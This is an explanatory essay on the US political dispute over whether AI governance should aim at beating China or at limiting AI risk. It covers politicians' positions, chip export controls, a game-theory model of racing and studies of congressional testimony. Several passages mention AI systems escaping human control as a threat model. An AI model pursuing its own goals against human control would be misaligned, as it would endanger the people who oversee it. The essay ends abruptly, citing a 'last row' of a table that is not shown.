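# China competition or AI risk: the political disagreement over what AI governance is for

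## The two arguments and where they came from

AI governance consists of the laws, government policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Politicians disagree about its main purpose. Some want it to keep their own country ahead of its rivals, above all China. Others want it to prevent harm from the technology. Many argue for both, sometimes in the same speech. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

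Scholars of political communication call arguments of this kind frames. Robert Entman, whose definition they cite most, wrote that people frame a subject when they select certain parts of it and make them stand out. He adds, in passages quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, that a speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Even a true frame draws attention away from whatever the speaker left out.

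In the competition frame, the problem is that the United States could lose its lead in AI to a capable and determined Chinese state. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in 2025 that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", as Fox Business reported in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The argument also has a moral part, about which kind of government would hold that power. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced a national commission's 2021 report, Schmidt and Work wrote of "a values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and abroad. The usual remedies are public money for research, faster construction, few domestic rules, and limits on what China can buy.

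In the risk frame, the problem is harm from AI itself, whoever builds it. The harms range from invasions of privacy and chatbots that hurt young users to attacks with biological weapons and systems that escape human control. They arise, in this view, because companies build and release systems that nobody fully understands. Governments that met in Britain in November 2023 accepted much of this in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. The remedies in the risk frame are safety tests, legal duties for developers and agreements between countries.

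### Four positions

The China competition argument is about who leads in AI, and the AI risk argument is about what could go wrong. A person can therefore accept both, only one, or neither, which makes at least four positions.

Cruz wants to put beating China in AI first and regulate lightly. In *Sen. Cruz*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, he opposed any set of rules that "slows down innovation and lets China get ahead of us". He proposed a regulatory "sandbox" in *ICYMI*, his committee's repost of a September 2025 op-ed. The sandbox would give AI developers more freedom to test and deploy new products.

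Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants regulation first and does not accept China as a reason to wait. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying, about chatbots that may harm young people, that it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China". Some Republicans in Congress have moved partly towards his position. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced bills to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

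Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to keep its lead in AI because the technology is dangerous. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he argued that if the United States and China are nearly level, each has every reason to keep pushing forward, and neither can risk stopping to check its own systems. He called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But a country with a two-year lead, he argued, could spend six months of it making its systems safe. A country can build that lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to hold China back by limiting chip sales, though he conceded that the plan "may be futile". His company competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also help its business. Anthropic has since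 kept to both parts of the argument. Its *2028* (2026) calls an American and allied lead essential, and the company has separately proposed a framework for how governments should address catastrophic risks.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI because he thinks it endangers both countries. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese researchers together at the Capitol and warned that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of AI. One of his guests, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, acknowledged the rivalry but asked for "safe zones" where the two countries could still work together on safety. Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

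Much of the disagreement among these four is about how dangerous AI is and whether China would keep an agreement. Amodei and Sanders both think advanced AI could be catastrophic. But Amodei expected the United States and China to race by default, and guessed that treaties might make things "10% safer", a gain he thought worth taking. Cruz and Amodei both want an American lead, but Amodei wants it partly to allow time for precautions. Tegmark's point about chatbots applies whatever China builds, because it concerns products that harm American teenagers.

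Vocabulary is a poor guide to who holds which position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the competition argument in the language of AI risk when he answered Sanders by saying that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

### The tools of American policy

Congress passes laws for the whole country, and each state legislature passes laws for its own state. Companies rarely build a different AI model for each state, so a law in one large state can effectively set the rules for the whole country. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Its opponents ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

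Pre-emption is the federal power to override or block state laws on the same subject. Congress can use it to replace state rules with a national standard, or to remove them and put little in their place. A safety advocate might support the first use and oppose the second, so we can learn little from someone's support for "pre-emption" without knowing the details.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. An executive order ordinarily cannot override a state law by itself.

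Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. For AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and they work through technical thresholds. The first broad limits on chips for China, in October 2022, capped a combination of computing power and the speed at which chips communicate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a new chip, the H800, stayed within the limit because it communicated more slowly, and that large numbers went to China before officials closed the loophole in 2023.

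Politicians can use the China argument to support almost any of these policies. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* that the competition is real but that people also use it "to unlock" other policies, including pre-emption, faster building and export controls. He thought each should be judged on its own merits.

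### From the first hearing to DeepSeek

Both arguments came up at the first congressional hearing devoted to AI, which Sen. Ted Cruz chaired on 30 November 2016. In his opening remarks, which his office published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security. CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that he also asked about SkyNet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and about Elon Musk's fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called the systems of the day "idiot savants". The witnesses agreed that it was time to start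 thinking about the dangers, but their main request was for federal research money.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan the following July. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners called AI "a new focus of international competition" and admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Americans have quoted the 2030 goal ever since, but they have paid less attention to the passages on safety, which call for ethical rules, a system for tracing responsibility, and the ability to assess and control AI security risks by 2025.

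An article in Transformer, a publication on AI politics, dates American fear of losing an AI race to this plan. Cruz's remarks show that the fear was a little older, though the plan gave people a document and a deadline to point to. The article openly criticizes the race narrative, and Transformer's main funder has long backed work on catastrophic risk.

Congress then set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Its 15 members included three of the 2016 witnesses: Moore, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The commission's *Final Report*, published in 2021, concluded that China could surpass the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It recommended doubling non-defense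 spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinate with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment.

The commissioners did discuss risks, mostly military ones. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons but proposed talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability. They also asked the United States to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Their main recommendations hardly addressed the risk of an AI system escaping everyone's control.

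That worry reached export policy by another route. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at the University of Oxford. He went on to advise the Biden White House, and reporting cited by Transformer traces the chip controls of October 2022 to several officials, including him. The most forceful step yet taken against China's AI industry therefore came partly from people who were also worried about AI itself.

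ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after those controls, made the subject familiar to the public. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among the signatories, along with professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Politicians could less easily dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction now that it came from the people building the systems.

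The AI risk argument reached its diplomatic high point that November at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the European Union. They agreed that many AI risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", but they committed to very little, since each government kept the right to set policy according to its own circumstances and laws.

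On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, described it as the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's "reasoning" model. A week later investors sold off American technology shares, erasing $1 trillion in value, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and also described a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive". The investor Marc Andreessen compared the release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

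People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1 model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that R1 justified the president's decision to scrap Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, because the order would have burdened American companies in ways that China might never burden its own (eNCA, *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*). But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, before the market had reacted, so the model's success can hardly have been his reason. Amodei thought that R1 followed an existing trend of falling costs, and that it made export controls more important.

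### What the evidence can show

Reasoning and formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, Amodei calculates that a country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still lead. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the real lead is two years or two months.

Speeches and lobbying papers are better evidence of which arguments people expect to persuade an audience than of what the speakers believe. In January 2026 the Republican Brett Guthrie invoked the race with China at a committee session on a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. That same month the Democrat Gregory Meeks invoked it to criticize the sale of chips to China. Counting such phrases would put the two men on the same side.

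Government decisions are better evidence of priorities because they commit money and create enemies. But their causes are harder to establish, since a decision usually has several motives and, as with R1, an official may find the best public reason for it afterwards.

Roll Call cites a 2025 survey in which 37 percent of Americans rated their country's leadership in AI "critical", and a 2026 poll in which 80 percent were concerned about AI. These figures don't show that concern about AI outweighs the desire to lead, because the questions and scales were different and a respondent could agree with both. A trade-off question, which makes people choose between two goals such as stricter rules and a lead over China, allows a better comparison, but the answer depends on how the pollster describes each choice. Polls also reveal little about salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when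 nobody prompts them, such as when they vote.

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts or questions and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. This is the best test of whether a frame changes minds, but it is artificial. A participant may read one paragraph once, while a voter hears both arguments for years from politicians she already likes or dislikes.

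Surveys of officials and experts get closer to the people who make or advise on policy, but the samples are often small, those who reply may differ from those who don't, and a legislator's private view may not predict a vote. Comparisons with other countries can show whether the American pattern is inevitable, but countries differ in many ways at once, and official texts need careful reading. For example, an American who read only the 2030 target in China's plan would see a race and miss the concern about safety in its chapter on supervision.

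## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if America restricts its own companies, China will win. This argument has four premises.

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI.
2. It matters greatly which of them leads.
3. Safety rules slow down the country that adopts them.
4. China will not slow down in return.

If all four are true, an American safety rule helps China catch up. The rule could still be worth having if it prevents more harm than the lost time causes. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, criticizes people who skip this comparison. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could. He accepts that countries compete over AI but concludes that deregulation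 doesn't make them safer.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

The word "race" refers to two contests. One is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The other is to sell AI and put it into everyday use in factories, offices and phones. China is plainly competing in the second, but the evidence on whether it is competing to build AGI is mixed.

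China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Transformer. The planners want to spread AI through existing industries, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. They promised in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that commits them to very little. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

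Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu raised only about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

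In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list other signs that no AGI race was under way. Governments were investing little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. A year later, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

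These sources are less independent than they look. The 2025 paper has two authors, both of whom also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article.

People who think the race is real can reply that low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs in their present position. They might be more willing to make that bet if their position improved. A government's published plans may also leave out some of its aims. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public", and they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

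The best reply to the claim that China isn't racing to build AGI is probably that it could stay close behind the United States, and even reach AGI, without planning to. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 model about three to six months behind its American equivalent in April 2026. But if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American developers slow down.

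### What the leader would win

The argument that leading in AI could give a country a decisive advantage depends on AI that does AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next faster than people could, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country that entered this period a few months ahead could end it far ahead. Some analysts fear that such a country could find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, removing the threat of nuclear retaliation.

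James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack, even one planned by a superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive tools into more hands. In the second case, a country's lead would offer it little protection.

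Leads in AI have also been short. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and he thinks it foolish to give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, found that freely available models regularly catch up with the leading ones within months. But all this evidence comes from a time when people still did most AI research, so it can't rule out an intelligence explosion in which the leader pulls away.

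Some of the officials who talk most about winning the AI race don't expect a decisive win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks said America wins if the world runs on American technology. A country can regain lost market share later, so a race for market share gives it much less reason to take catastrophic risks.

### How much rules slow the leader

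Tests and safety reviews take time and staff. Rendall and colleagues want more attention to safety but accept that developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore it. China is only three to six months behind, so a rule that delayed American developers by half a year could erase their lead.

Abiri replies that good rules often help an industry. He writes that companies told researchers clear governance streamlined their work, and that investors prefer markets where they know who is liable for what. But much of the research he cites is about pollution. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt inventions that repay the cost of compliance, and a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. These findings count against the claim that regulation always cripples an industry,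 but they don't show that AI developers, who measure their lead in months, can accept every delay without losing it.

How much a safety rule slows a country down depends on the rule. A ban on chatbots that flirt with children takes almost no time away from frontier research, while a compulsory pause in training could delay it by six months. Even Sacks said in September 2026 that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. He concluded that worried companies could slow down on their own.

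When safety rules do slow developers down, their benefits matter. Abiri sorts the benefits by period, using a scheme that Amodei presented to the Senate in 2023. In the near term, rules could limit cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. In the medium term, they could make it harder for small groups to build biological weapons, and in the long term, they could help people keep control of AGI. America's lead would not help Americans who die in an epidemic caused by an American model. Abiri is convincing on this point, but he goes too far when he calls all of the deregulators' promises false, since some rules would slow developers down.

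### Would China slow down too?

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed him. But according to 观察者网, Amodei also warned that China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back expecting China to do the same and China did not. He therefore wanted strict verification of any agreement. In the near term, he would slow down only as far as the lead of the United States and its allies allowed.

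The Chinese government called Amodei's plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the same essay, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. An industry observer quoted in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Because Beijing was rejecting a plan designed to keep China behind, we can't infer how it would answer an offer of equal limits.

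Another objection to the premise that China won't slow down is theoretical. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that in the AGI contest, each side does better by racing only if the other races too. It would then be stable for both countries to race or for neither to. If so, American politicians who insist that China will never stop could help make that true. The argument depends heavily on the payoffs, about which the two philosophers admit some uncertainty. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage will want to race even if the rival doesn't.

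Some cooperation is possible even if neither country slows down, because no government benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They propose sharing AI safety methods in the same way.

### A model of the race

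*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so in the model precautions always slow a team down.

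The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

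Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then also be just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

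If the leader has a capability of 0.7, the follower has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving enmity would raise safety to 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

So the model gives some support to both Amodei, who wants a larger lead, and Sanders, who wants less enmity. But a policy that increased both the lead and enmity by half would leave the danger unchanged. This is a concern with chip controls, which are meant to widen the lead and which Beijing resents.

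Armstrong and colleagues did not include laws in their model, but it is easy to add one to the example.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader alone must reach 0.5 | Follower | just under 0.3 | just over 70% |
| Leader alone must reach 1 | Follower | just under 0.8 | just over 20% |
| Both must reach 1 | Leader | 1 | 0% |

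The case against regulation is right if a rule requires a safety level of 0.5 from the leader alone. The follower then overtakes, takes less care than the leader would have taken, and makes a disaster more likely. A rule of 0.4 or below would change nothing, because the leader would choose 0.4 anyway. Under a very strict rule the follower wins, but the world is safer than with no rule because the follower can beat such a careful leader without cutting many corners. The best result comes from a rule for both, but it would need inspectors because the follower could still gain by cheating. Its payoff would be almost 0.8 if it cut its safety and won, against 0.5 if it kept to the agreement.

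The most surprising result in the paper is that information about a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous than no information at all, which complicates the case for inspections. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. With five teams and public capabilities, it is 67 percent.

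Two states differ from these teams in several ways:

- There is one winner in the model, and only its precautions matter. If China builds AGI six months after the United States, the safety of both systems matters.
- The teams choose once, while governments can negotiate for years, inspect, retaliate and share what they learn about safety.
- The lead is a matter of luck in the model. Governments can change it with money, spies or chip controls.
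- A state is not a single team. American companies also race against one another, and a national rule that binds them all could relieve that pressure.
- Some safety research makes AI more useful as well, so precautions need not always cost speed.
- Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Some Cold War Americans said "Better dead than Red".

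The first two differences seem the most important because they create chances to cooperate that the teams never have. The percentages are not real-world forecasts.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei set out his "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. According to Transformer's summary, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to the necessary chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a much stronger military alliance.

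Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China, and he feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last forever. But he also wanted the lead for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that America could "cash in" some of its lead by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. It could later negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

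This argument has some merit. In the race model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. The United States can also work on its lead without Beijing's consent.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for how the lead might be used. AI companies would first accept outside safety assessments. The leading companies in democracies would then agree on common standards, and after that governments with different political systems would try to coordinate. Meanwhile, he believed tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

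The lead may be only a few months long, which leaves little time for safety work, and somebody has to decide to use it that way. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would care about a safety regime, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. A president who believes that will want to keep the lead, however large it grows, rather than use it for safety work.

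Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race, two of which are that the United States could lose it and that it could lead to war. Each side could misjudge the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than missiles, and might hand over more military decisions to machines to save time. A government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before it was too late. They are fairly cautious about this last possibility, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a country with nuclear weapons. Even so, a race would worsen tension over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made.

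The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether. Racing leaves less time for alignment and draws researchers away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. The authors consider this the gravest risk because neither country would survive to win. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could serve a dictator at home as well as one abroad. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* had already rejected Amodei's strategy as contrary to America's security interests.

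Critics of the entente need optimistic assumptions too. Rendall and colleagues admit that governments might not accept the monitoring a treaty would require. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, even if a treaty restricts chips. A treaty might therefore only provide extra time, as a lead would.

### The dangers of race talk

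If enmity makes a race more dangerous, speeches that increase enmity could too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the first to examine this, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered both the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for alternative ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration.

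Talk of a race could do damage by itself. A government that believes it is behind may treat safety as an obstacle, a worry that *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws from an earlier paper. Researchers who see foreign colleagues as opponents may stop sharing what they know about preventing accidents. *Against the new space race* adds that comparisons with the moon landing suggest a single winner and put pressure on governments to regulate less.

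Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

That is an anecdote, and nobody has measured how much race talk changes what governments do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real events, including fierce competition for researchers and China's announcement of its 2030 goal. If politicians stopped mentioning the race, the competition would continue, but they might find it easier to agree on limits to it.

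## What politicians and companies say

A Senate subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the chamber. The topics ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, and 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for beliefs about AI that technology companies brought to the hearings and that senators took up. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, read the testimony in passages of about three lines, and grouped statements that expressed the same idea.

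Leach found three beliefs. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second is that nobody can stop it. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests, and that countries inevitably compete to spread their own.

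Dally asked senators to weigh security and abuse "against preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said China was insisting that its AI support Communist Party values, and he wanted to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's rules, which is a different argument from saying that America must beat China.

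Leach's category of AI nationalism is broader than the competition frame. It includes Sam Altman's request that new laws spare small companies and open-source developers, in which he mentioned no other country. She coded the hearings alone and published examples without counts. She writes that industry made up ten of sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, so industry's exact share is unclear.

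The biggest gap in Leach's study is risk. None of her three themes is about danger, because she was studying the ideas that help companies avoid regulation. Yet Amodei presented his forecast of AI-assisted biological weapons at one of these hearings, and Leach quotes Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Her study is good evidence that Democratic senators made the competition argument too, but it doesn't show whether they made it more often than the argument about risk.

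### Reports from the states

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those had published reports. The study divided the subject into nine areas, such as health, education and farming. In each area, a report scored 0 if it left out the benefits of AI, 1 if it mentioned them in passing, and 2 if it discussed them properly. The study scored risks the same way.

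The 18 reports scored higher on benefits than on risks. For government services, they scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in farming. The difference across all areas was far larger than chance would explain.

Part of that difference may come from the scoring. The states tended to describe benefits area by area but to discuss risks such as bias and misinformation in general terms, and a general warning earned no points in any area. However, more reports gave responsible governance as a reason for the committee's work (15) than gave economic growth (11). The competition in those 11 was mostly for jobs and businesses. California, for example, wanted companies "to locate and hire here".

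The state reports rarely discussed the most extreme risks. The researchers compared them with 65 documents that classify the dangers of AI. Of those documents, 48 percent discussed AI pursuing its own goals or otherwise conflicting with human ones, while none of the state reports did. Only 13 percent of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the documents. The comparison is a little unfair, because the documents were about risk and many of the committees had been told to find uses for AI. Most of the reports also date from 2023 and 2024. Even so, people who worry about losing control of AI had almost no influence on these committees.

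### What the methods miss

Researchers who sort text by hand can recognize an argument whatever words a speaker uses, but the result depends on who does the sorting. One reader might take Coons's remark as a wish to beat China, and another as a worry that governments will use AI for repression. Researchers usually check for this by having two people sort the same passages separately and reporting how often they agree. Leach worked alone, and in the state study, several researchers drafted the categories but only one of them applied the finished list to all 18 reports.

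Counting words avoids that problem, but it groups together politicians who invoke China for opposite purposes, and it can't show whether they mention China as a reason or out of habit. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House hearing in January 2026 that talk of winning the AI race with China had become common, and he worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy, according to Roll Call.

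Neither study tracks the two arguments over time, so we can't tell from them whether talk of China has grown faster than talk of risk.

### One race, many policies

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, centers on competition. It says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The race it describes is for market share rather than AGI. The administration concluded that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". According to Transformer, it also wanted faster construction of AI infrastructure, fewer state AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

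Republicans in Congress have extended the argument about competing with China to broadband permits and coal power. At a hearing on broadband permits, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, compared how fast America and China build high-speed rail and said of China, "that's who we're competing with". Andy Barr of Kentucky said that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building new coal-fired power plants. He wanted more American coal to power data centers.

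Democrats have mostly used the AI race with China to attack the Trump administration. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said there seemed to be an "overwhelming consensus" that America must lead. He then accused the administration of giving up that lead by treating limits on chip sales as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". He had a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China.

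The parties don't divide neatly over chips, however, and politicians who are equally serious about the race can still disagree about whether to sell chips to China. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, backed a bill to require devices that verify where certain chips are, so that officials can tell when someone has diverted them. He too said it was about "winning the AI arms race". Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat quoted in Roll Call, said the United States can try either to stop China from developing the technology or to make China depend on American products.

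Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Chips are essential to AI, so limits on them are directly relevant to the race, whether or not the limits work. Barr is right that power matters, because data centers need a lot of electricity, but China's coal plants don't show that the power has to come from coal. The link between broadband permits and AI is weaker still.

Politicians also have an electoral reason to mention China. Many voters blame data centers for higher energy prices. Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, thought talk of a race with China could help activate Republican voters and make data centers "more palatable". He doubted this argument would work, because voters were not accepting a similar one about the cost of the war in Iran.

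### Who promotes the race

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". Other companies have since used the same rivalry to support very different requests. Most of these examples come from Transformer. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* takes the position in the last row and urges democracies not "to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

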